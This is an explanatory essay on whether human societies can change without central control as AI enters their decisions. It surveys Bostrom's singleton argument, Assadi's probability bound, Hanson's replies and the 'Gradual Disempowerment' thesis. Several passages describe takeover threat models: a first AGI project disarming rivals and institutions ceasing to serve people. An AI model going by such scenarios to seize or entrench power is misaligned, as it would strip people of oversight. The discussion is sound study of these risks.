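# Can human societies evolve without central control when AI takes part in their decisions?

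## What central control and social evolution mean when AI helps decide

Human societies change in two broad ways. Sometimes a parliament, a ruler or a company board decides on a change and carries it out. Far more often, customs, firms, languages and laws shift through many separate choices that nobody coordinates, which social scientists call cultural or social evolution. AI systems now take part in those choices. Households ask chatbots for advice, firms plan with them, and government offices use machine learning to sort cases. Researchers disagree about where this leads. Some expect that if control of AI stays spread among many people and organizations, society will gradually reach a state almost nobody wants, and they think only a single authority could prevent this, while others fear such an authority more.

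A society is under central control if one body has the final say over its important decisions, or over the AI systems that shape them. In a decentralised society, many bodies decide separately, with or without common rules, and none can overrule all the others.

### Who builds, who decides, who makes the rules

Building and owning an AI system, using it to decide, and making the rules for it are different activities, and each can be centralized or dispersed. Suppose a million households ask one company's model whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage. Such a number is plausible, since half of US adults used generative AI outside work by November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Use is almost completely dispersed because each household makes its own decision. Ownership is central because one company trains the model and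 can quickly change it for every household. Rule-making could be central or dispersed. One national regulator might write the rules, or several agencies with overlapping powers, or nobody.

A million separate decisions may not be very independent. If the model tends to recommend fixed rates, households will tend to choose them, even though no one gave an order and perhaps no one at the company intended it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect some tendency of this kind. They treat large models as a tool for condensing what other people have written, closer to markets and bureaucracies than to minds, and they point out that such models work best on situations common in their training data and worst on rare or new ones. That could make a culture more uniform. They think it could also become more diverse if developers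 build sets of models that have different perspectives and argue with each other. Either way, the number of people making decisions is not enough to show how decentralised a society is.

In government too, the agency making a decision often uses AI that an outside vendor wholly or partly built. Brookings found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which US federal agencies disclosed the developer.

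Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use "centralisation" only for rule-making, to mean the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of AI. They treat it as a spectrum, with trade near the centralised end, under the World Trade Organization, and environmental treaties much less centralised. An argument for a single global rule-maker is therefore not an argument for a single global AI company, though the two are easy to confuse.

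### Social evolution, guided and unguided

Social evolution is change in institutions, practices and values through variation, copying and selection. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?* illustrates it with the past tense of "to chide". Some people say "chid" and others "chided" (variation), people pick up whichever form they hear (copying), and if "chided" is easier to remember, it spreads (selection). The same steps apply to ways of screening loan applications. Banks try different methods and imitate each other, and the methods that make money replace the rest. This example fits the definition because researchers in the field count norms and institutional rules as culture too, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* explains.

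AI can alter every one of these steps, as Brinkmann and colleagues argued in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) takes up their argument, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". The usual example of new variation is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move came from the program's games against itself, not from human play, and AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would choose it. Chatbots affect copying by passing on knowledge. Recommender systems affect selection by determining what people see and can therefore imitate.

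Researchers can test whether people retain what machines discover. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) combines a transmission experiment with a simulation, and reports that people can understand, pass on and keep machine-discovered strategies. The conditions include that people can learn the strategy fairly easily and can see that it works. This result concerns problem-solving and does not show that the same is true of laws or values. AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, with limited human direction) may also evolve among themselves. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that a population of them already meets the conditions for this, since their behaviour varies with the underlying model and the prompt.

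Social evolution is unguided when no one chose its overall direction. Genetic selection is typically blind, whereas people select and design cultural traits on purpose, but social evolution can still be unguided despite these deliberate choices. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of farming as an example. Farmland fed more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Nobody chose this change for humanity, and Stone Age technology gave nobody the means to do so.

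Assadi calls a future evolutionary when competition drives it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as an election, does not count, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied but lies within the range that the dominant actors would have bargained for at the start. The distinction is not sharp in practice. *The Choice Transition* treats the barriers to choosing a long-run direction as a matter of degree, since people managed to eradicate smallpox, but the present world hardly looks like what people in the 1870s were hoping for.

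### Order without a controller

The economist Friedrich Hayek spent six decades studying how order arises in a society without a designer. He called it spontaneous order. One of his examples is tin. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and users economise on tin without being told to and without knowing why it became scarce. The price sums up knowledge scattered among people who never meet, some of it tacit (known from practice and hard to put into words).

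Hayek's spontaneous order depends on rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Friedrich Hayek* contrasts it with a central plan, which aims at an end state by specifying what roles people will play and what they will win. In a spontaneous order, government supplies a stable, known framework of rules and acts as referee, leaving the result to the players. Barry (1982) quotes Hayek as expecting such an order to form "under the enforcement of universal rules of just conduct", so it needs an enforcer. With AI, many cases fall between a general rule, such as a law that makes every lender give reasons for a refusal whatever model it uses, and central control, such as a ministry picking the model and setting its approval rate.

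Barry asks where the universal rules come from, a question Hayek never quite settled. If they too evolve unguided, nothing guarantees that they are good, but if someone designs them, society again relies on some central design. Hayek seems to have come to doubt that lawmakers would stay impartial, because lawmaking lets them collect concentrated benefits while the costs are spread over the whole population.

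Rules matter most when separate choices that are each sensible lead to a result that everyone dislikes. Economists call this a collective action problem. For example, two insurers might both use AI to settle claims. Each can pay staff to check the AI's decisions, or drop the checks and undercut its rival. The annual profits below, in millions, are invented.

| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B drops checks |
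|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checks** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| **Firm A drops checks** | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

Firm A makes more by dropping the checks whatever B does. If B keeps them, A makes 12 instead of 10, and if B drops them, A makes 6 instead of 4. The same is true for B. So both drop the checks, customers lose trust in the whole trade, and each firm makes 6 when it could have made 10, even though neither made a mistake.

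Now suppose a law fines any firm 3 million for dropping its checks. A firm that drops them then makes 9 instead of 10 if the other firm keeps its checks, and 3 instead of 4 if the other drops them, so both keep them. Any fine above 2 million would have the same effect. The authority that collects the fine does not have to settle claims or run either company, but it must be able to fine both. If firm B is outside the law's reach, B drops its checks and makes 12 while A obeys and makes 4. Much of the case for a world authority comes from this last situation, because firms and states compete across borders and national laws stop at them.

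Real examples of this trap include nuclear disarmament, which Assadi mentions, and carbon emissions, which Farrell and colleagues mention. Market prices may leave out the harm from emissions until a state steps in, for instance with a tax. But plenty of unguided change involves no such trap, as with the spread of "chided", which hurt nobody.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

How much AI changes any of this depends partly on its role in a decision. It can filter the information a person sees, advise the person, decide subject to human review, or act alone.

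AI can shape decisions even when it only filters what people see, which looks like its most modest role. The US Department of Justice has reported a use of machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. By Brookings' count, it is one of 32 uses across government that had a rights- or safety-impacting label in 2024 but no equivalent label in 2025. In more than half of these cases, the stated reason was that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision. That may well be accurate, but an investigator cannot weigh a threat that the software ranked too low for them to see. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) makes a similar point about recommender algorithms, which in effect determine whom their users trust.

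Businesses are increasingly using AI for advice. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme for small American firms. Of the businesses that use AI, 42% used it for financial analysis and business planning, up from 18% in 2024. Alumni of such a programme are hardly typical of small firms, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

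US federal rules label an AI use "high-impact" when the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome, which is the nearest thing to AI that decides subject to review. Agencies must report on testing, monitoring and ways to appeal for these uses. They listed 445 of them in 2025, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, as Global Government Forum reported in *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Some were in health care billing and diagnosis. Yet Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders often cannot tell how real the review is, which is a problem for accountability (an actor's duty to explain its conduct to a forum that can impose consequences).

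AI that acts alone was still rare in small firms in 2026. In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos, which MHL News covered in *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 6% of the workers who use AI said they automate workflows with minimal human involvement, while 64% said they mainly use it to draft, summarise and brainstorm. The most autonomous systems probably run outside small firms, so the 6% is a poor guide to the whole economy.

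### How many firms and public bodies use AI

Estimates of AI use in the US depend on whether they count firms or workers. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI in some business function from December 2025 to May 2026, as did 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau widened its question in November 2025, so these figures can't be compared with earlier ones. They also count each firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, puts the share at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, and reports that 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer functions. About 41% of US workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

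Executives report much higher numbers. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese outlet @IT, summarises a survey of about 6,000 firms that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026. Across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used some AI technology, and in the United States 78% did. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it, so a firm that "uses AI" may have leaders who barely use it. In the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI* (2025).

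The fullest count of AI use by public bodies comes from the US federal government, whose agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%. The difference seems to come from the 2024 figure, since GovExec counts 1,757 uses that year and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. NASA's list alone grew by about 2,260%, to 425, according to FedScoop, and some of the growth at other agencies probably reflects better reporting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, directs agencies to include uses that they have retired or not yet launched, and exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. About half of the 3,611 uses were in operation or on trial. The count also doesn't measure how many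 decisions each use affects.

The spread of AI is itself a fair example of social evolution. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 19% of small-business workers said AI adoption at their workplace was driven mostly by employees trying out tools on their own, while only 11% credited direction from the organisation.

### Three questions and four positions

Whether decentralised evolution can last, whether it will, and whether it would be good are separate questions. It might be able to last if states signed the right treaties, but end because they never do. It might also last for centuries and be miserable, as farming was for many early farmers. Assadi keeps these questions apart. His definition of an evolutionary future leaves open whether such a future would be bad, and he concludes only that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about how the world will go.

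Writers take four competing positions on these questions. Some hold that uncoordinated competition will erode what people value unless the world forms a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Theorists of gradual disempowerment expect people to lose influence even if nobody seizes power, because economies, cultures and states that no longer need human participation may stop serving human interests. Others see concentrated control as the greater danger, because whoever controls the most capable AI could make their own rule or values extremely hard to reverse. Advocates of polycentric governance want several independent centres of authority that overlap, check one another and share some rules.

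## The case that unguided competition needs a central authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for a singleton, or central authority. Later writers, including Assadi, build on his argument. He describes a future in which technology keeps improving and organisations grow more complex, but the things people care about gradually disappear because competitors who do without them get ahead. This could happen without a war, plague or coup.

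Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that evolution, biological or cultural, will go on producing good things just because it has produced so many already. The first is that the past may have been luck. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before anything there could think about its origins. Everyone able to look back would still live on one of the few remaining planets and would see a long record of progress, so the record can't show that the odds were good. The second is that even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that the same process will continue to benefit intelligent beings.

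### Two ways competition could remove what people value

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, people learn to scan a brain and run it as software, which he calls an upload. Uploads copy themselves and compete for work. Later they learn to separate a mind into modules, and they find it cheaper to rent modules for arithmetic, then language, then even decisions about their own lives, than to keep these abilities themselves. An upload that keeps its whole mind loses income and, over time, is outcompeted. If the most efficient combinations of modules happen not to be conscious, the result is a rich and clever society with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom objects to biological humans being replaced by machines that feel nothing, not to their being replaced by machines as such.

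In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and sport partly because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest way of life might be endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Both scenarios are speculative, and brain scanning of this kind does not exist. But the argument depends more on fast copying than on scanning, and Bostrom notes that artificial intelligences could also copy themselves almost instantly. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy grew faster than the population, partly because children take years to grow up and most couples want fewer than they could support. Software can be copied without that delay. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy doubles every year while its population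 of digital workers doubles every month. After one year there are 4,096 times as many workers but only twice as much output, so income per worker has fallen to about a two-thousandth of what it was. In practice the population would stop growing well before then, once a worker earned just enough to cover its running costs.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Many such displays attract mates, which software does not need. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches to judge borrowers, and future agents could let an auditor inspect them directly. Some displays are also not worth keeping, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

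### Why resisting alone does not work

Bostrom contrasts agents who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake, whom he calls eudaemonic, with agents who put everything into growing and multiplying. As an invented example, suppose each group starts with half the world's wealth. The eudaemonic agents spend part of their income on music and leisure, so their wealth grows by 3% a year, while the other group's grows by 5%. After a century the eudaemonic agents are 19 times as rich as they were at the start, but their share of the world's wealth has fallen from 50% to 13%. After three centuries it is about 0.3%.

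That might mean that the music lovers go on living well while owning less and less of everything, or that their competitors use their greater power to take the rest. Bostrom counts even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the competitors would use up space and matter that could have served better purposes. People who care more about how well someone lives than about how much of the universe they own may find it far less alarming. The harsher outcome would alarm nearly everyone, and its likelihood depends on whether property rights hold against owners who keep getting stronger.

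Preventing such agents from arising would be very hard. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but agents also change when they learn, grow, add new abilities or meet new ideas. Stopping all of that would require a static society. Some people alive now would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it gave them an advantage.

So Bostrom considers changing what competition rewards. Taxing the outsourcing of mental functions, and giving the money to minds that don't outsource them, would let outsourcing continue where it is most profitable while keeping those minds viable. He gives three reasons why a free market would not do this on its own: enforcement of property rights may fail, values may drift from one generation to the next, and the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, so people who all want it could each leave the others to pay for it.

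A single country could pass such a tax, but competition would resume between countries. Those without the tax would grow faster, and the country with it would eventually have to repeal it or become marginal. A country that foresaw this might repeal the tax years before any rival overtook it. The two insurers would face the same problem if the law applied to only one of them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitor to take advantage of its lower productivity.

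His term "singleton" covers more than world governments. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code with some means of enforcement. A strong enough treaty among the great powers would qualify, even if no member had the final say. A singleton could also leave daily life mostly alone and permit experiments, provided it kept the ability to step in later.

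Bostrom's argument is conditional. If competition would by default remove what people value, he argues, taking control of evolution is the only way to prevent it. He sees no strong reason for or against that assumption. He treats what to promote now as a separate question, since a singleton could also become an oppressive regime that nobody can remove.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi asks how confident anyone can be that competition won't decide humanity's future, and cites the spread of farming as a precedent. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. The precedent shows that competition can lead the whole species to an outcome it did not intend. Assadi accepts that it is weaker evidence of what happens once people have telephones, treaties and satellites.

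He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but do harm in the long run. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement. A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors, because nobody could conquer it for falling behind. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands were in that position, since farmers had no ships able to reach them. (A later section takes up whether AI favours defence or attack.)

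If none of the three exists, Assadi finds it difficult to see what would stop competition. That gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi supplies no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. If each of the three conditions has a 70% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At 90% each it is 73%, and at 50% each it is 12.5%. Someone who gave all three the same chance of failing would have to put that chance below about 37% to get the bound below 5%. In this sense, dismissing an evolutionary future requires confident beliefs.

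It is a lower bound because the three conditions only make choice possible. A world government might still leave competition unchecked, choose badly, or collapse. Assadi points out that even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time that the Earth can support life.

The 34% bound rests on the strong assumption that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail. Competition might instead push the world somewhere almost nobody wanted in only half of those cases, since its direction could happen to be acceptable, or habit and imitation could matter more than competition. The bound would then be 17%. The 34% also assumes that humanity survives. A 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would lower it to about 27%. None of these probabilities comes from a track record, so the calculation is more useful for showing what a person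 believes than for determining how likely the outcome is.

AI could make an evolutionary future easier or harder to avoid. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can, would not have to die. It could store its goals with error correction and return to an earlier version of itself if they shifted. If such systems enforced the rules, a society could keep to a chosen direction for much longer than any past government has, though whether that would be welcome depends on who chose the direction.

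### A dangerous invention or a runaway lead

A world authority might also seem necessary to prevent a sudden catastrophe. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's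 population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

His examples call for different kinds of authority.

| Imagined discovery | Who does the harm | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want to destroy cities | Close surveillance in every country, with pressure on states that refuse |
| Whichever state strikes first wins safely | Powerful states | A global body able to ban the weapon and inspect for it |
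| Emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees | Very many ordinary emitters | A global body able to make every state do its part |
| A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who judged it safe | Probably neither, since they would go ahead even if well coordinated |

Surveillance matters most for a bomb that is easy to make. If one person in a million would use it, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 of them, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted. Emissions build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The slow erosion in Bostrom's 2004 paper is more like the emissions case, and taxes might be enough to address it. A need for some global enforcement therefore doesn't imply a need to watch everyone.

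Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He declines to judge whether the benefits of stronger surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers. The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

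A world authority might also arise without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its publisher describes as closer to work in progress, starts with the first project to build AGI. Someone in that project has to decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious answer is the project's own board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself until it was far more capable than people, the project could gain a lead large enough to disarm every other military and stop anyone else from building a similar system. Unless others checked it in time, the project would decide what happened next in the world.

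How likely this is depends on how fast the AI improves, how long it keeps improving and how little it relies on outside suppliers, and Forethought says nobody currently knows. It considers a private company the least likely to end up in charge, because the company's own government could monitor it and take it over. A government project would face threats from other states, which could cut off essential chip-making components. For this scenario, Forethought tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, under rules to be renegotiated after a fixed number of years. Bostrom's argument is about whether the world should want a singleton, but if this scenario is at all likely, people may also have to decide how to constrain one they never agreed to create.

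### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson accepts much of Bostrom's forecast but rejects his remedy. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that with enough further selection, people's descendants, biological or artificial, will simply and consciously value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. He expects a society frozen in this way to rot, and does not think the attempt is worthwhile.

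Bostrom's singleton would redirect selection without having to stop it, so the objection that it would cause stasis is partly mistaken. Hanson has a better objection. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at winning its approval. The government would then have to keep rewarding the right traits while everyone it governed was under pressure to influence what it rewards. A small version of this problem arises in Forethought's note. If votes were allotted by population, the country that added citizens fastest, perhaps digital ones, could take control of the project. Forethought therefore suggests fixing each country's share of the votes in advance, but concedes that the shares could later become badly disproportionate. Hanson allows that some arrangement might make reproduction serve other values too, but doubts it would last. Neither he nor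 Bostrom has evidence on whether a government could maintain such an arrangement for centuries.

Hanson's other worry, cultural drift, is that selection among cultures is now too weak. Norms change quickly, and selection removes too few of the harmful changes. According to *Our Big Oops*, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture, which leaves much less variety to select from. Cultures also rarely die now, because of wealth and peace. The shared values that a world government might protect are already changing fast. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson therefore prefers a society in which capitalism runs most things. For example, governments could be run for profit, or investors could pay parents to raise profitable children. He expects some norms against the worst effects of competition to survive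 in such a society.

Bostrom and Hanson are both partly describing the fact that modern people don't behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Bostrom calls this a disequilibrium and says that it and slow human reproduction have let living standards rise. Hanson sees habits that make a culture less likely to last as a fault that will eventually correct itself, perhaps painfully.

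He is right that a defender of present values has to say which ones, and why those of 2026 rather than 1926. But how long something lasts is a poor measure of its worth. Assadi notes that fitness and moral desirability are different properties, and that it would take a separate argument to show they always go together. Early farming lasted even though it left many farmers hungrier than the foragers they replaced. The drift theory is also hard to test, because testing it requires knowing which of today's norms are harmful before the cultures that hold them have failed.

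Hanson doubts that human-level AI will directly solve cultural drift, but he takes hope because capitalists make, own and shape it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about nearly the same prospect. He argues that even if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, good values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose out to "locust-like" values of growth and power for their own sake.

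### When people have chosen against competitive pressure

Societies do sometimes resist competitive pressure without a world government. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, dealt with overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots over the year. The fishers monitored this themselves. It presumably helped that anyone who found another boat on their spot knew at once that someone had cheated. States have managed something similar on a much larger scale by limiting the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

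Countries also keep costly policies when no agreement requires them to. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and Assadi suggests they could become more competitive by relaxing the rules. Constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive options. These cases are evidence against the claim that competition always eliminates less competitive options quickly. But Assadi gives two reasons why they may be weak evidence about the long run. First, rich societies can tolerate inefficiency, but they may not stay so far above subsistence. Second, technology changes so fast that no set of institutions stays advantageous for long enough to displace the rest. If technological change slowed, the most competitive institutions might have time to do so.

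Assadi is also unsure that anyone can do much about it. He measures tractability as the risk if nobody acts minus the risk if people make the best effort that can reasonably be expected. If well-organised efforts cut a 34% risk to 33%, the tractability is one percentage point. He suspects the true figure is low, because if competition overrides people's choices, their choice to prevent this may not count for much either. Pushing for a world government also raises the risk of global tyranny, and he suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising.

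The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI and the US-China dialogue on AI are therefore now testing his second condition. Neither obliges anyone to slow down. A slowdown that suits everyone can still fail for two reasons, which Assadi takes from research on why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid.

The first is private information. Each side would want proof that the other was not secretly training a more powerful system, but providing that proof could reveal how a side's own systems work. Cryptography might eventually let a state prove one fact without disclosing anything else. But verification software can be rigged, as a programming contest in 2015 showed. Contestants wrote software that was supposed to confirm, under an imagined disarmament treaty, whether an object was a real warhead. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object containing very little fissile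 material, letting a state get credit for dismantling a fake.

The second is commitment, because a country that came out of a pause stronger could make new demands, and no court could hold it to its word. One proposal is for each party to deposit a large sum beforehand and lose it if it cheats. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a milder incentive, helping countries with civilian nuclear power and withholding that help from those it believes are building weapons.

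Pacing AI looks harder than phasing out CFCs, because a state that leads in AI may gain military power over its rivals. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging comparison. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that they might destroy each other, and Bostrom estimates that eliminating most of these weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Treaties did help keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Talks about AI could likewise be useful yet fall well short of what Assadi means by strong coordination. The clearest sign of such coordination would be a country that leads in AI slowing down because it agreed to, with its rival able to verify that it had.

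## The case that institutions stop serving people when they stop needing them

A world authority that could hold competition in check would still need some reason to go on serving the people it governed. Governments and companies have such a reason today, since they can't run without workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take this reason away without a sudden jump in what AI can do, and without any person or machine seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

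1. People act through large systems such as markets and governments. These mostly produce roughly what people want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep the systems in line partly through deliberate acts, and partly because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
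5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift the same way, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Critics mostly accept that AI may replace a lot of human work, but they doubt that votes and laws would lose their force as a result, or that people would let that happen.

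### Steering on purpose and steering through dependence

Explicit steering is what people do to influence a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit steering is the influence people have because the system can't work without them. A government that wants the police to break up a peaceful protest has to worry that voters will punish it at the next election, which is explicit steering. It also has to worry that officers with relatives in the crowd will refuse the order, which is implicit steering. This second worry can restrain the government even if nobody has organised a refusal in advance. If machines did the policing, the government would only have to worry about the election.

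Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underestimate implicit steering because no one has ever seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes their claim hard to test. Their historical evidence is that states extended schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later. This suggests that dependence on citizens helps to create rights. It is weaker evidence that rights disappear when the dependence ends, because a society can keep a right for reasons unrelated to why it was granted.

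Some of the ways people deliberately steer institutions also depend on those institutions needing them. A strike only works if the employer can't easily replace the strikers, and a boycott only works if the customers' money matters to the company. Votes are different, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. Much of the disagreement is about whether votes would be enough to keep institutions serving people.

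### The economy, culture and the state

Household spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People earn money by working, and firms decide what to produce based on what people buy. If AI does the work, most people's incomes fall unless the government redistributes income, and firms have less reason to produce what those people want.

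Individual firms would still have good reasons to go ahead. A company that insists on human checks may lose business to one that doesn't, like the insurers in the earlier example. AI workers would be quick to copy, as Bostrom noted. Employers must also pay social contributions for their staff and follow rules on wages and safety, while few equivalent rules apply to AI. If students and firms expect AI to take over a job soon, they invest less in training for it, which can speed up the change by leaving fewer people able to do the job.

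In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are well off but have less and less say in how the economy runs. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, leaving most people unable to afford housing even while entertainment costs almost nothing.

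Culture has depended on people to carry it. Harmful beliefs can spread and last, but a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to die out with that community. Printing presses and cameras didn't change this, since people still had to write, read and pass things on. AI can do all three, so a destructive ideology could persist in AI systems even as it lost its human followers. AI could also try out new slogans and stories much faster than people learn to resist them. As an example of a milder outcome, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

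States need people to pay taxes, fight, and run the administration. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. AI could take over much of policing, tax collection and legal drafting, and help a government predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, and even on what existing laws meant.

The economy, culture and the state can correct each other, as people usually expect, but they can also influence each other in harmful ways. Voters can make governments regulate companies, and public opinion can turn against an industry. Yet tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have similar reasons to lobby, and more money to do it with as they grew. If the state had the power to keep AI from manipulating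 culture, it would also have power over what citizens hear. More direct control by voters over the state wouldn't help much if AI had already shaped what they wanted.

### When a state taxes AI profits instead of wages

Taxes show how a government could come to need its people less. In a hypothetical country, 10 million workers each pay 8,000 a year in tax on their wages, 80 billion in total, and companies pay another 20 billion on their profits. Then AI takes over most of the work. Wage taxes fall to 10 billion, but five AI companies now pay 22 billion each, so the government has 20% more to spend than before.

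Suppose the government can also spend 4 billion a year on training and health care that would raise wages, and therefore wage taxes, by 10%.

| Invented figures, in billions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 80 | 10 |
| Tax on profits | 20 | 110 |
| Extra wage tax from the 4 billion programme | 8 | 1 |
| Wage tax lost if half of all workers strike for a month | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Profit tax lost if one AI company leaves | not applicable | 22 |

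Before the change, the programme brings in twice what it costs. Afterwards it loses 3 billion a year. The government can afford the programme more easily than before but no longer has a financial reason to fund it. A strike by workers barely affects the budget, while the departure of one AI company would cost about fifty times as much, so a government that looked only at its revenue would listen to the five companies.

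The way countries fund social programmes can make this worse. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that payroll taxes generally pay for programmes such as retirement and health care, so replacing workers with AI reduces funding for the programmes that could support them. A government could fix that by funding them from other taxes.

The government could also share out the new wealth. Paying each of the 10 million people 6,000 a year would cost 60 billion, or half its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that this would keep people fed, but they object that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who used to depend on thousands of different employers would now depend on one payer, which no longer needed their taxes. A government that cut payments to a region after it voted for the opposition would lose hardly any revenue.

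### How far the comparison with oil states holds

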